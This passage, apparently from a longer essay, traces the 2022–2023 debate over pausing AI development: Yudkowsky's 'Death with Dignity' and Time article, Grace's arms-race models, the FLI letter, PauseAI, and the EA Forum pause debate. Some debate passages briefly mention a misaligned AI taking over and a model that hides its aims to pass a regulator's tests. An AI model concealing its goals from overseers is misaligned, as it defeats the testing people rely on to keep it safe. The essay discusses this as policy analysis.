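Before publication, the researcher Andrew Critch reminded Yudkowsky that pessimism about coordination can be self-fulfilling, since people who think it impossible will not try. Yudkowsky added a preface saying that some leaders at DeepMind and Anthropic would probably rather coordinate than destroy the world. He also wrote that a world that ends in a year is better than one that ends immediately. This seems to conflict with his answer about public fear, where he had seen little point in gaining two years.

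### "Death with Dignity"

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced on LessWrong that MIRI had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". The title was an April Fool's joke, but he was serious when he wrote that MIRI had not solved alignment and that nobody else would solve it in time. A reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), restated his view that humanity is very likely doomed because nobody has a plan that could plausibly work, and that people should still do whatever most improves the log odds of survival.

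Yudkowsky awarded one point of "dignity" for each doubling of the odds of survival, which are *p*/(1 − *p*) if the chance of survival is *p*. Raising the chance from 1% to 2% earns about one point, as does raising it from 50% to 67%. The scale gives people a reason to keep working when they expect to fail, because small improvements to a tiny chance count as real achievements.

The scale does not favour technical work, and a year's delay would also earn points if it improved the odds, but Yudkowsky did not propose trying for one. He thought that if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, Facebook's AI lab would destroy the world perhaps a year later. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), his long list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that if the leaders held back, they would only postpone the end unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely worldwide. He meant this as a reason for despair,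 but nine months later he called for something very like that worldwide halt in Time magazine.

"Death with Dignity" weakened the case for building a friendly AI first more than the case for stopping AI research. In 2008 Yudkowsky had preferred a small technical project to a political campaign because the project looked vastly easier. Once he gave the project almost no chance, he lost that reason for preferring it, and a campaign with poor odds might be the better bet. Some readers soon used the post in this way. They cited it in reply to one person who argued that building a friendly AI first was an alternative to stopping research, and to another who remembered Yudkowsky putting the chance of an unfriendly AI at only 30%.

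MIRI did not draw that conclusion at the time. A colleague of Yudkowsky's said that some staff were more pessimistic than others, and that five researchers surveyed a year earlier had put the danger at 66% to 98%. He recommended clearer thinking, more candid discussion and new approaches to alignment, which he still considered the main obstacle to a good future.

### The containment post

The first widely read argument for stopping was lc's "What an actually pessimistic containment strategy looks like", which LessWrong's *Slowing Down AI* index dates to 5 April 2022, four days after "Death with Dignity". Israel believes that an Iranian nuclear bomb would threaten its existence, and it works hard to delay one. lc compared this with the behaviour of people who said they expected AI to kill everyone, and proposed persuading the best AGI researchers to stop. lc had already tried this in the online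 chat of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that builds open language models, and the reception was fairly good.

The plan depended on talent being scarce. A reader objected that Google, Tencent, the American National Security Agency and thousands of startups were all developing AI. lc answered that very few people could do the research that brought AGI closer, and that the second-tier labs were already about ten times less effective than DeepMind. If so, a few persuasive people could slow AI somewhat by talking to the right researchers, without the decades of mass politics that Yudkowsky had described in 2008.

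lc accepted that the plan had a limit. If AGI became a matter of spending a few billion dollars on a known recipe, or if computing power were the only thing missing, persuading researchers would no longer work. Anthropic's founders already believed that models would keep improving with more computing power. The nearer they were to being right, the less time lc's plan had.

Readers raised other difficulties. One warned, in the top comment, that a researcher who feels attacked will dismiss later and better arguments. Someone who had grown up among supporters of cryonics, the freezing of bodies for possible revival, thought their passion had made a sensible idea look more eccentric. Another reader feared that the most worried researchers would quit, leaving AGI to people at Meta who did not care. lc replied that worrying does little good if the researcher is still speeding AI up, and that anyone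 who became worried but stayed in the job might push the lab towards safety. People who knew the policy groups suggested that advisers hoped to be trusted in an emergency, when governments will accept drastic measures, and that agitating beforehand would lose them that trust. One reader pointed out that Israel's methods against Iran have not been peaceful, though lc was proposing persuasion.

One commenter had argued against slowing AI down for years. He had reasoned that governments struggle to limit fossil fuels even though climate scientists agree about the harm, and that they would struggle more if the only recognised experts were oil engineers and executives, which he saw as the situation with AI. So he had wanted to win over the AI industry, and not antagonise it with calls for bans. He changed his mind partly because his median estimate for the arrival of AGI had moved from about 2040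 to about 2030, which left too little time to win people over. He had also stopped counting on bans becoming easier as the danger became more visible.

lc had called the subject taboo. Several people disagreed, including one who thought the idea obvious and was surprised that it got so little discussion, while another admitted to feeling inhibited in a way that was hard to put into words. lc withdrew the word and settled for having met "a lot of weird resistance". The post eventually collected 687 points, more than Grace's later essay. One reader took its popularity as a sign that the consensus against the idea might never have been real. Votes on LessWrong can reward a good argument as well as a correct one, and they build up over years, but the score does suggest that a good many people were more open to the idea than the earlier silence implied.

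### Alexander's reasons for staying friends

On 8 August 2022 Scott Alexander published an essay called "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", which the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) released in audio the next day. He compared AI to an imagined "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace went to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored of protesting and become a coal baron. Two of the biggest AI safety teams, he wrote, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest companies making AI more powerful.

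Alexander laid out the case for breaking with the AI labs before responding to it. The argument was that people who wanted to delay superintelligence could copy the environmental movement by peaceful and legal means. They could "glare a little" at a friend who took a job making AI more capable, or push for regulation, even if it was clumsy. European rules on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power had effectively stopped both industries.

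Grace later summarised his reasons for not doing this. A campaign by the AI safety community would mostly slow the United States and discourage the friendliest, most careful companies, so reckless ones would finish first. Preventing this would require a worldwide agreement, and some countries are large, frightening and hard to talk to. Campaigning would also betray friends in the labs, whose goodwill helped to get safety taken seriously there.

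In 2015 Alexander had criticised OpenAI because its openness might help the most careless developer. He now feared that criticising the labs would help that same developer. The reasoning is consistent, but it exempts the careful labs from pressure, since any pressure on them helps someone worse. It also assumes that these labs are careful enough, and far enough ahead, for their winning to make a difference.

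A LessWrong reader argued that fossil fuels are hard to restrict because the whole economy runs on them, whereas genetically modified crops were new and governments could block them without losing much right away. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT's release, AI was more like the crops. Anyone who accepted the comparison had a reason to act before businesses depended on AI.

That November, Orpheus16, Olive Branch and Larsen (2022) argued in *Ways to buy time* that more alignment researchers should leave technical work and try to delay dangerous AI. They recommended gentle methods, including talking to AI researchers one at a time, making the danger more concrete, and looking for flaws in the safety plans that big labs were likely to rely on. Even so, Rohin Shah of DeepMind commented that he was quite a bit more pessimistic about moving people out of technical research.

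### Grace's case

AI Impacts published Grace's "Let's think about slowing down AI" on 22 December 2022. In it, she summarized the field's history as a short comic dialogue in which some people spend fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, then give up. When somebody suggests stopping the dangerous AI instead, they answer that it would be delusional to try to coordinate so many people. Grace objected that people put enormous effort into overcoming enormous technical difficulties but treated political difficulties as a reason to change the subject.

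She thought people should "probably" try to slow some AI research, though this was a first guess and she had no strong view about any particular measure. By slowing down she meant reducing the general speed of progress, moving people and money from risky research to safer research, or halting whole categories of work until there was strong confidence that they were safe. She acknowledged that researchers had thought about differential technological development and about coordinating at some later stage, but she thought they had neglected slowing AI down now and openly describing it that way.

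Grace suspected that people neglected the idea partly for reasons that had little to do with argument. Some hoped AI would cure ageing and might die before it arrived if it were delayed, even though the delay would not harm future generations. Others disliked siding with Luddites, found the science too interesting to give up, or wanted to avoid a fight. Some associated "slow down AI" with sabotage and terrorism, whereas she meant measures such as lobbying labs to agree on when to hold back a model. She also noticed that people tended to treat every pressure as either unlimited or zero, so they considered a rule worthless if it missed one dangerous project. Yudkowsky had often relied on this reasoning in his case against a halt.

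She had been collecting objections for months, and answered many of them:

| Objection | Grace's answer |
|---|---|
| A delay would last only a year or two | Research, diplomacy and public opinion can all change in a year, as opinion on Covid did in a few weeks, and regulation often delays things for much longer |
| Nobody could convince enough people | Strangers usually took the danger seriously when she raised it, and convincing the ten most important leaders of labs might be enough |
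| Regulators don't understand AI | People can slow an activity down without understanding it, and do so all the time |
| AI researchers would feel betrayed | Many of them share the fear, and none has a moral right to endanger the world |
| Safety-minded people can do more inside the labs | If an AI is uncontrollable, the opinions of whoever switches it on matter little, though she would still pay a lot to be in the room |
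| Faster progress now may be safer | This is plausible, but so is the opposite, and she knew of no decisive analysis |
| Research might never start again | Delays usually end, and she could not follow the reasoning well enough to answer it |

Grace's evidence that people are easy to convince was mostly anecdotal. It included a driver in Santiago and a make-up artist who gave her a long rant about the dangers of AI. But a reader on the effective altruists' forum said that friends and family thought the idea was crazy. Grace had better evidence about researchers, whom she had surveyed herself. The median respondent in machine learning gave AI a 5–10% chance of causing human extinction.

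She also objected to the word "we". People would say that if "we" slowed down, China would win, or that "we" would lose our friends in the labs. She answered that most people are in neither the United States nor the AI safety community, and could campaign for a slowdown without betraying anyone. If only fear of China kept American leaders from restraining AI, she argued, China could propose a mutual slowdown and expect them to accept. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and perhaps a hundred had replied, much as Americans would.

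### Technologies people have held back

Grace thought much of the resistance to slowing AI came from a belief that any valuable technology is inevitable. She countered with a list of technologies that caution or ethics had slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified crops, human cloning and geoengineering. By her account, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

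Technologies can also go undeveloped for years when nobody opposes them. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. Grace inferred that economic pressure is weaker than people assume.

Sotala and Yampolskiy had dismissed giving up AI because they knew of no general-purpose technology that humanity had abandoned for good. Grace's examples show that people often slow down valuable technologies, which is all she needed to show. They do not refute Sotala and Yampolskiy, because most of the technologies are narrow and several went ahead in the end. The examples are less convincing as a guide to how hard it would be to slow AI, since human cloning and strep vaccines did not have some of the world's richest companies built around them. Nuclear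 power is a closer match because it had large firms and governments behind it, and public fear still set it back.

Her list also includes human genetic engineering. Countries could gain an advantage from it, but hardly any pursue it, even without an explicit agreement to abstain, and China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. Yudkowsky had cited the same field as evidence that public fear is too crude to steer. They can both be right, because he wanted a public reaction that would leave room for one good project, while she wanted one that slowed the whole area. Blocking the good project does much less harm if nobody knows how to run it.

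The same example supports her view that coordination doesn't require a world treaty that everybody is tempted to break, which is how people tended to picture it. She pointed out that hardly anyone eats sand, because hardly anyone wants to, and that nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, because it would look odd. If AI is likely to kill whoever builds it, good information might achieve much of what a treaty would. People who disagree about the danger would still be tempted, so stigma and local laws would have to deter them.

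### When racing is irrational

Grace's most original argument concerned the arms race. She began with a simple two-player game in which building costs one unit. If only one player builds, that player takes ten units from the other, for a net gain of nine. If both build, each loses one, and if neither builds, nothing changes. Whatever the other does, each player does better by building, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

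She then supposed that building might destroy everything, which costs each player ten units. Call the chance of this *p*, and let it be the same whether one player builds or both do. A lone builder pays one unit, loses ten with probability *p* and otherwise gains ten, which comes to 9 − 20*p* on average. If both build, each can expect −1 − 10*p*. A player who stays out while the other builds loses ten either way, to destruction or to the winner. Grace worked through the cases of no danger, a 50% chance and certain destruction. The same rules give these results:

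| Chance of destruction | Build alone | Both build | Stay out while rival builds | Best choice for a selfish player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | −1 | −10 | Build |
| 20% | +5 | −3 | −10 | Build |
| 50% | −1 | −6 | −10 | Copy the rival |
| 95% | −10 | −10.5 | −10 | Never build |

Starting a race stops being worthwhile when the danger passes 45%, and joining one stops being worthwhile at 90%. Between those figures, each player wants to build only if the other does, so it helps a great deal if they can reassure each other that they won't build.

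Few researchers put the danger as high as 45%. But in the game, extinction is no worse than losing everything to a rival. If extinction is instead ten times as bad, a loss of 100 units, starting a race stops being worthwhile when the danger reaches about 8%, which is within the range the median researcher gave Grace.

Increasing the loss from extinction does not by itself change the choice of a player whose rival is already building, because in this game two builders are no more likely to cause extinction than one. If each project instead carries an independent 10% chance of extinction, a player who stays out can expect to lose 19 units, ten from the risk that the rival kills everyone and nine from the chance that the rival survives and wins. A player who joins faces a 19% chance of extinction plus the expense of building, for an expected loss of 20. Racing is then irrational even for an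 entirely selfish player whose rival is certain to race.

All these numbers are invented, as Grace said of her own. They illustrate that the existence of a rival isn't enough to decide whether to race, and that anyone who wants to race must also estimate how much danger a second project adds.

Grace's friends argued that even if racing will probably kill everyone, it may be worth it for the few futures in which humanity survives and the winner's values shape everything afterwards. She built a spreadsheet to test this. In it, each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and some of its safety work also helps the other side. For one example, she chose numbers that made racing look attractive. An unaligned AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival puts nothing into safety and has a 5% chance of spoiling even a good outcome.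 A player who puts everything into safety gives up a 50% chance of winning, but half of that safety work carries over to the rival.

The best choice in Grace's model was still to put everything into safety. A rough calculation, in which a utopia scores 1 and anything much worse scores 0, shows why. If both sides race, the winner's AI is unaligned and the future is worth about 0.86. If one side does only safety work, the rival wins with an AI that has, say, an even chance of being aligned. The future is then worth 0.95 if the AI is aligned and about 0.86 if it isn't, or roughly 0.90 on average. The careful side gains more from making the rival safer than it loses by letting the rival win. This result depends on the rival using the safety research, which Grace's friends doubted would happen, and Grace said her models were probably not very good.

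### Replies from researchers at the labs

Shah doubted that slowing down would help, for two main reasons. First, a slowdown would build up overhangs in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, which would make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later. Second, the measures people were likely to get would fall hardest on careful developers, because a company that admits it is building something dangerous is easier to shame or regulate than one that says it is only making useful software.

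Grace's point that clumsy regulation still slows things down does not easily answer the second of these. Clumsy rules may well slow AI overall, but they can also change which labs are ahead. If the careful labs lose more time than the others, powerful AI arrives somewhat later, but from less careful developers. How bad that is depends on whether the careful labs knew how to make such an AI safe, which the two sides had not settled. If they did not, losing their lead would make little difference.

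Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, pointed out that slowing AI down covers several different measures. Grace had acknowledged this in her definition, but she treated them together in her general case, and Shah's objections apply to some much more than others. A limit on the size of training runs lets chip production continue, so unused hardware accumulates. A limit on making chips, which Grace also suggested, avoids most of that, though researchers could still find better algorithms in the meantime. Appealing to researchers' consciences draws people mainly from the labs whose staff have worried most about the danger. A law that covers every large developer can also bind those who never worried about it.

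## How did a minority argument become a public campaign in 2023?

When Grace published her essay in December 2022, people worried about AI were debating a slowdown mostly with one another. Five months later, tens of thousands of people had signed a letter asking for a pause, Time had published Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt, and five people had protested outside a Microsoft office in Brussels. Few of the arguments were new, but OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, millions of people had tried them, and some of those who had given up on politics began to think that governments might listen.

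### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed

After ChatGPT was released in November 2022, people who wanted to warn the public about superintelligence could point to a computer that held a decent conversation. Previously, they first had to convince people that this might one day be possible. The race between the labs also became much easier to see. Microsoft had put $13 billion into OpenAI, Google was trying to catch up, and GPT-4 came out less than four months after ChatGPT.

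A few people had prepared for this. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, described his preparations in a LessWrong discussion, *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared for this moment?* (2023). He had expected Google to see language models as a threat to its search engine once they scored well enough on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. He had been to a rich person's party where well-connected guests were getting anxious about AI. So during 2022 he gave up much of his technical work to write for wider audiences, and he delayed a finished paper for months so that it would appear after GPT-4.

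Most of the field had no such plan. In the same discussion, a researcher at an industry lab recalled expecting public concern to grow slowly, with the community asking for a little more as each new group was persuaded. The researcher would have wanted some "huge asks" ready in advance if they had foreseen such a sudden jump in concern. Another participant thought the community had done well, considering that AI risk had become a fairly respectable worry within months.

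Politicians were paying attention too. In *The rag-tag group trying to pause AI in Brussels*, Volpicelli (2023) reported for Politico that Sam Altman was touring Europe to meet heads of state while members of the European Parliament, already working on an AI law, pressed for an international conference. In 2008 Yudkowsky had thought that a political campaign needed, among other things, a public already willing to listen, and by the spring of 2023 there were signs of one.

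### The six-month letter

The Future of Life Institute's staff wrote *Pause Giant AI Experiments* with advice from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and the heads of several AI nonprofits. The institute dated it 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out, and released it on 29 March.

In its letter, the Future of Life Institute asked labs to immediately stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and to include "all key actors". Safety rules written during the pause were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large pools of computing power, make developers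 liable for harm, and fund safety research.

The letter supported its call for a pause by citing OpenAI's recent statement that at some point the most advanced projects might need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The institute agreed and wrote, "That point is now."

The letter's reasons for a pause included propaganda, the automation of satisfying jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", so people who cared about only one of these could sign. The best-known signatories, besides Bengio and Russell, were Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Mila, the Quebec research institute that Bengio founded, publicised his support on the day of release in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* (2023). Two days later the organisers counted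 more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories, and the total eventually reached 31,810. The early list was unreliable because somebody had shared the letter on social media before its release and pranksters had added false names.

The pause's six-month length was awkward to defend. When critics asked whether other countries would catch up, the Future of Life Institute replied that six months was too short for that. But it also admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer, so the pause could not do most of what its organisers hoped for. They thought it might at least build political will, and they suspected that the labs would welcome a break if their competitors had to take one too.

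Critics also complained that the letter fed hype about AI and drew attention away from harms such as discrimination, misinformation and job losses. The organisers insisted that they cared about these harms too. But a letter about minds that might replace humanity was unlikely to persuade critics who thought talk of superintelligence mostly helped AI companies sell their products.

Many signers in the safety community wanted something different from what the letter requested. Scott Alexander later called it a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported, because people had signed to show support for one of the stronger positions it fell between. He also noted that most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare before training their next big models. If so, a lab could have complied with the letter without changing its plans.

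### Yudkowsky's answer in Time

Yudkowsky did not sign. Time published his explanation, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, on the day the letter came out. He thought the letter was "understating the seriousness of the situation and asking for too little to solve it", though he also thought a six-month moratorium would be better than none, and he respected the people who had signed.

Researchers had needed more than sixty years to get from the first ideas about AI to the systems of 2023, and Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long. He had long argued that they would also have to succeed on the first serious attempt. If he was right, a halt would have to last thirty years or more, and he did not set an end date.

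Under the halt he described, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the specialised chips on which companies train their models, and track every GPU sold. They would also cap the computing power that anyone could use to train an AI, and lower the cap over the years to make up for better algorithms. Suppose the cap starts at 10²⁵ calculations and researchers halve the computing power needed for a given level of ability every year. After ten years, about 10²² calculations would be enough to train a model that once needed 10²⁵. If the cap were still 10²⁵, it would permit models that would have needed roughly a thousand times as much computing power when the cap was set.

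The article became notorious for its passage on enforcement. Yudkowsky wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a GPU cluster, other countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He argued that they should fear a broken moratorium more than a war, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum were split. Some thought he was only being frank about what it means to treat AI like nuclear weapons, since a treaty that nobody will enforce is not worth much. One reader pointed out that Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that China, unlike Iraq and Syria at the time, has nuclear weapons.

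Much of this dispute depended on how likely people thought extinction was. A reader who put the chance of doom below 20% called the plan "absolutely insane", but conceded that it made sense for somebody who put it above 99%. For someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, even a flawless ban lowers the risk by only five percentage points, and a few points' extra risk of nuclear war could cancel out much of that benefit, whereas Yudkowsky thought there was almost nothing to lose.

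In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that even a handful of major governments could not hold back AGI for more than a couple of years. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* partly explains what had changed by 2023. He wrote that friends had been telling outsiders about the danger, and that the outsiders tended to say "maybe we should not build AGI, then". He called this a saner response than any he had heard from the industry in twenty years, and it gave him "a tiny flash of hope". He did not claim that a halt was likely, but he thought people who reacted so sensibly deserved to hear what it would take.

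Some forum readers feared that the article would make everybody worried about AI look unhinged. One of them tested this by sending it to four friends outside the movement. The first couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone but trusted the experts enough to favour slowing down drastically. Another wanted safeguards but found the article overwrought. The friends' reactions fit what Yudkowsky's own friends had told him, though four people are a small sample. Within days the article had come up at a White House press briefing.

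### A sentence the labs could sign

On 30 May 2023, Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement declaring that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who ran the three leading labs, among the signatories. Bengio, Russell and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, also signed, as did professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Nobody in Meta's leadership signed the statement.

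The lab leaders could sign because the sentence committed them to nothing. Signing the pause letter in March would have meant agreeing to stop work that their companies depended on. In May they only had to agree that the danger was real and important, which most of them had said before. People who wanted a thirty-year halt and people who planned to train a larger model that summer could both sign it.

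The organisers had wanted the statement to be short. In a preamble that DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, they explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that a brief statement might help. They announced it on LessWrong as *Statement on AI Extinction*, hoping to bring the subject into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express in public without seeming cranky.

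The statement was very useful to pause campaigners, because nobody could now dismiss the fear of extinction as something only outsiders believed. It also let the companies look responsible while they kept developing AI. A critic could reasonably ask why anyone who believed the statement was still building the technology it warned about. The labs had answered for years that somebody else would build it anyway, and less carefully, and the statement did not require them to defend this answer.

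### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, the 31-year-old head of the Dutch software firm Ontola, became worried about AI after hearing a talk by Nick Bostrom. When ChatGPT came out, he put his job on hold and started PauseAI as a group on the chat service Discord. PauseAI's *About Us* dates its founding to May 2023, in Utrecht, but Volpicelli wrote on 24 May that the group had launched a month earlier, so it was probably active online before it was formally founded. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the group's name came from the Future of Life Institute's letter.

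Five people attended what PauseAI counts as its first demonstration, held on 23 May outside a Microsoft building in Brussels. One carried a placard that read "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". The group had about 140 members on Discord, most of whom, according to Meindertsma, worked in technology or had a background in AI safety. He had arranged to meet a European Commission official the same day, but the meeting was postponed.

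In its announcement of the protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the European Union in particular, to hold a summit on the risks of AI and to pause development "until we are sufficiently prepared". It argued that companies would not give up their competitive positions voluntarily, so governments had to impose the pause. It also argued that no government wanted to go first, so they needed to meet and agree on it together.

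PauseAI's founders accepted the old objection that a halt needs worldwide cooperation. Earlier writers had taken that as a reason to work on something else, but the founders asked for a meeting where governments might agree to cooperate.

PauseAI also used a simple comparison to explain the danger. It wrote that half of AI researchers thought there was at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI would end humanity, and asked whether anyone would board a plane if half its engineers thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. The comparison overstates the evidence a little. The figure appears to come from Grace's survey, in which the median answer was 5–10%, so PauseAI used the top of the range, though plenty of people would refuse to fly even at 5%. AI researchers were also guessing about something that had never happened, whereas aircraft engineers have crash records to work from.

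PauseAI's demands became much more detailed. By October 2024, the group was proposing a treaty for every member of the United Nations to sign and an international agency modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities (PauseAI, 2024). The treaty would allow a general AI system more powerful than GPT-4 only if somebody could guarantee its safety. A system would count as more powerful if it had over a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), took more than 10²⁵ calculations to train, or seemed likely to exceed GPT-4's abilities. The agency would also have to approve smaller training runs above a suggested threshold of a billion parameters, which is fewer than the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had in 2019.

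PauseAI's proposal also differed in two ways from the letter that gave the group its name. PauseAI wanted the ban to be permanent if alignment turned out to be impossible, and it wanted even a safe superintelligence to be under strong democratic control, because it would be too powerful for any one company or country. If falling costs let somebody train a dangerous model on ordinary computers, inspecting data centres would no longer work, so PauseAI suggested limits on publishing more efficient training methods and on improving chips. These limits would be far harder to accept than a pause that affected a few companies, and they show how much an indefinite halt would eventually have to cover.

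### Inside and outside

Holly Elmore, an American who had worked on animal welfare, began campaigning for a pause in 2023 and later ran PauseAI's US branch. That September she set out a theory of why such campaigns were missing, using a distinction familiar to animal advocates between the "inside game" and the "outside game". People playing the inside game try to change a system by working within it, for example by taking a job at a lab or quietly advising officials, while those playing the outside game put pressure on it through protests, petitions and appeals to voters.

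Elmore thought inside and outside approaches work best together. The Humane League, an animal charity, negotiates with food companies over how they treat chickens, but it also holds protests. More radical groups break into farms at night and film what they find. A company is more willing to sign a modest agreement with the negotiators when the alternative is worse publicity. She thought the AI safety community used only the inside approach, partly because its members were technical people and partly because the public had long regarded the subject as science fiction. She believed the public no longer saw it that way after ChatGPT.

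As an example of how pressure could help insiders, she cited Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, which needed the labs' permission to test their models for dangerous abilities. If voters demanded outside tests, she argued, the labs would need the testers' approval more than the testers needed the labs' goodwill. She also thought that inside work confused the public, since most people do not expect someone who fears a technology to help build it.

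Elmore wanted to shift the burden of proof from worried people, who had to show that the next model was dangerous, to companies, which would have to show that it was safe. She thought "pause" conveyed this better than "align" or "regulate", which a company could interpret to suit itself.

Her case relied on public support, which was substantial. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% were in favour, 13% were against and 18% were unsure. YouGov began the question by telling people that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter because of "profound risks to society and humanity", which probably raised the figure. Elmore cited other polls that found 58–61% support depending on the wording, and a repeat by the research group Rethink Priorities that found 51%. A poll in late August found 58%. None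 of these polls shows how many people would have changed their vote over a pause.

A forum reader objected that Americans are among the most pessimistic people in the world about AI, so their opinions are a poor guide to the prospects of a global pause. Elmore replied that the United States would lead on policy. That is a fair answer for the first stage of a campaign, but a worldwide halt would eventually also need support from more optimistic countries.

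The more serious worry was that outside pressure would damage the progress insiders had already made. One reader asked whether Microsoft's executives would still have signed the extinction statement if pause protests had started six months earlier. Others feared that AI would become a partisan issue, which Elmore called the biggest risk of her approach. She imagined Donald Trump adopting the slogan and his opponents immediately turning against it. She thought campaigners could do little about this except recruit supporters of every kind, and she expected AI to become political whether or not they took part.

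People also argued about tone. One commenter contrasted Martin Luther King with more confrontational activists and worried that hostility would make the debate angrier and less thoughtful. Elmore preferred to begin gently. She ruled out violence but not hostility, which she thought sometimes works when nothing else does.

### The September debate

Elmore's essay was part of a debate that Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism organised on the movement's forum, starting on 16 September 2023. The participants included researchers, campaigners and an anonymous employee of a major lab. Nearly all of them thought AI could be very dangerous, but they could not agree on what a pause meant, let alone whether to have one. No one turned up to defend the plan in the March letter. The main positions were roughly these:

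| Position | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Pause now for about six months | It gives researchers and politicians a little time | Chips keep improving, so AI may jump ahead when the pause ends |
| Pause just before AI becomes dangerous | Safety researchers get the time when they have the best models to study | People may not recognise the moment |
| Pause until a regulator can license large models | Strict regulation can last for decades | An AI that hides its aims might pass the regulator's tests |
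| Stop worldwide until there is good reason to think AI is safe | Nobody has to guess when the danger begins | Better chips and algorithms make it harder to enforce every year |
| Don't pause | Safety researchers can keep learning from new models | There may be no time left if a new model proves uncontrollable |

Nora Belrose of EleutherAI made the most thorough case against pausing. She thought alignment was going fairly well, because developers had made language models refuse harmful requests. She also argued that researchers had learned more from real models than from years of theorising. She predicted that careful researchers would obey a pause, while the least careful would move to countries that had not joined, or work for them remotely. Those countries would use the time to catch up, which would limit how long the others could pause. She expected the pause to then end in a rush, with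 developers holding a stock of unused computing power.

Her strongest argument is about who would disobey a pause, because it applies even if alignment is very hard. But it assumes that a pause would be easy to evade. Few countries could make the most advanced chips, and a pause that controlled the supply of those chips would leave defectors with much less computing power, at least for some years. Her optimism about alignment was more open to dispute. Several readers replied that a model trained to say the right things to the people who control it might have quite different aims, so a chatbot's good behaviour was little evidence that it was aligned.

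The best argument for starting early came from a campaigner who had written about the subject with Meindertsma. Many people in the field preferred to keep building, test each new model, and stop if the tests found something dangerous. He pointed out that this is also a plan to pause, only later. Stopping would mean persuading labs with thousands of employees, protecting the models from theft, passing laws and negotiating treaties, and nobody knew how long that would take. If this work began only after a test found danger, it might be too late.

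A sceptic answered that researchers learn more about where the danger lies from each round of testing, and that the tests might produce evidence strong enough to persuade people like him. This is a good reason to test models, but it doesn't remove the problem of delay, and people can campaign for the power to stop while testing continues.

Those who wanted to wait for the right moment to pause risked misjudging how far American labs were ahead of China's. With a two-year lead, the American labs could pause for almost two years just before building something dangerous and still finish first. But if the lead were only one year, the same pause would put China almost a year ahead. Another forum writer objected to the whole calculation. He argued that if the AI would really kill everyone, nobody would gain by building it first, and the pause should last until somebody knows how to make it safe.

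In *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"* (2023), Rob Bensinger of MIRI supported pausing large training runs through an agreement among many countries. Matthew Barnett, a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, feared that such a pause might never end, since some supposedly temporary bans on nuclear tests and genetic engineering had not ended. He argued that maintaining it would require increasingly harsh policing, and that AI would advance suddenly if it collapsed. Alexander doubted that a lasting ban needed a police state, since California had nearly stopped housing construction through ordinary regulation alone. Barnett replied that a housing ban still works if Switzerland ignores it, but an AI ban might not.

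Alexander ended up willing to try a limited pause. He put the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but he thought that without AI, humanity had more than a 50% chance of ruin or steep decline within a century, from causes including engineered diseases and political decay. He therefore thought a short pause could be worth it, but a permanent one would give up what he saw as the best way to escape those other dangers. One reader checked the evidence he had linked for the 50% figure and found that hardly any of it supported the claim.

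The debate changed a few people's views. David Manheim, who had argued for a pause backed by regulation, came to think that a full moratorium would be harder to achieve than he had supposed. He also concluded that the two sides mostly shared the same values but made different predictions, and that people who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause. The forum's users seem to have been at least sympathetic to campaigning. EA Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, an index of the posts, lists Elmore's essay at 263 points, the highest score, and Belrose's at 141. As with the votes for lc's post, the scores are only a rough guide to what readers believed.

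### MIRI gives up its old plan

MIRI had spent most of its existence on the mathematics of safe AI. In October 2023, it said in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that it had spent the year shifting towards "broad public communication", and gave the Time article and a TED talk as examples. It would still support some technical research, but this was "no longer our top priority". Malo Bourgon, who had long run its daily operations, had become chief executive that June.

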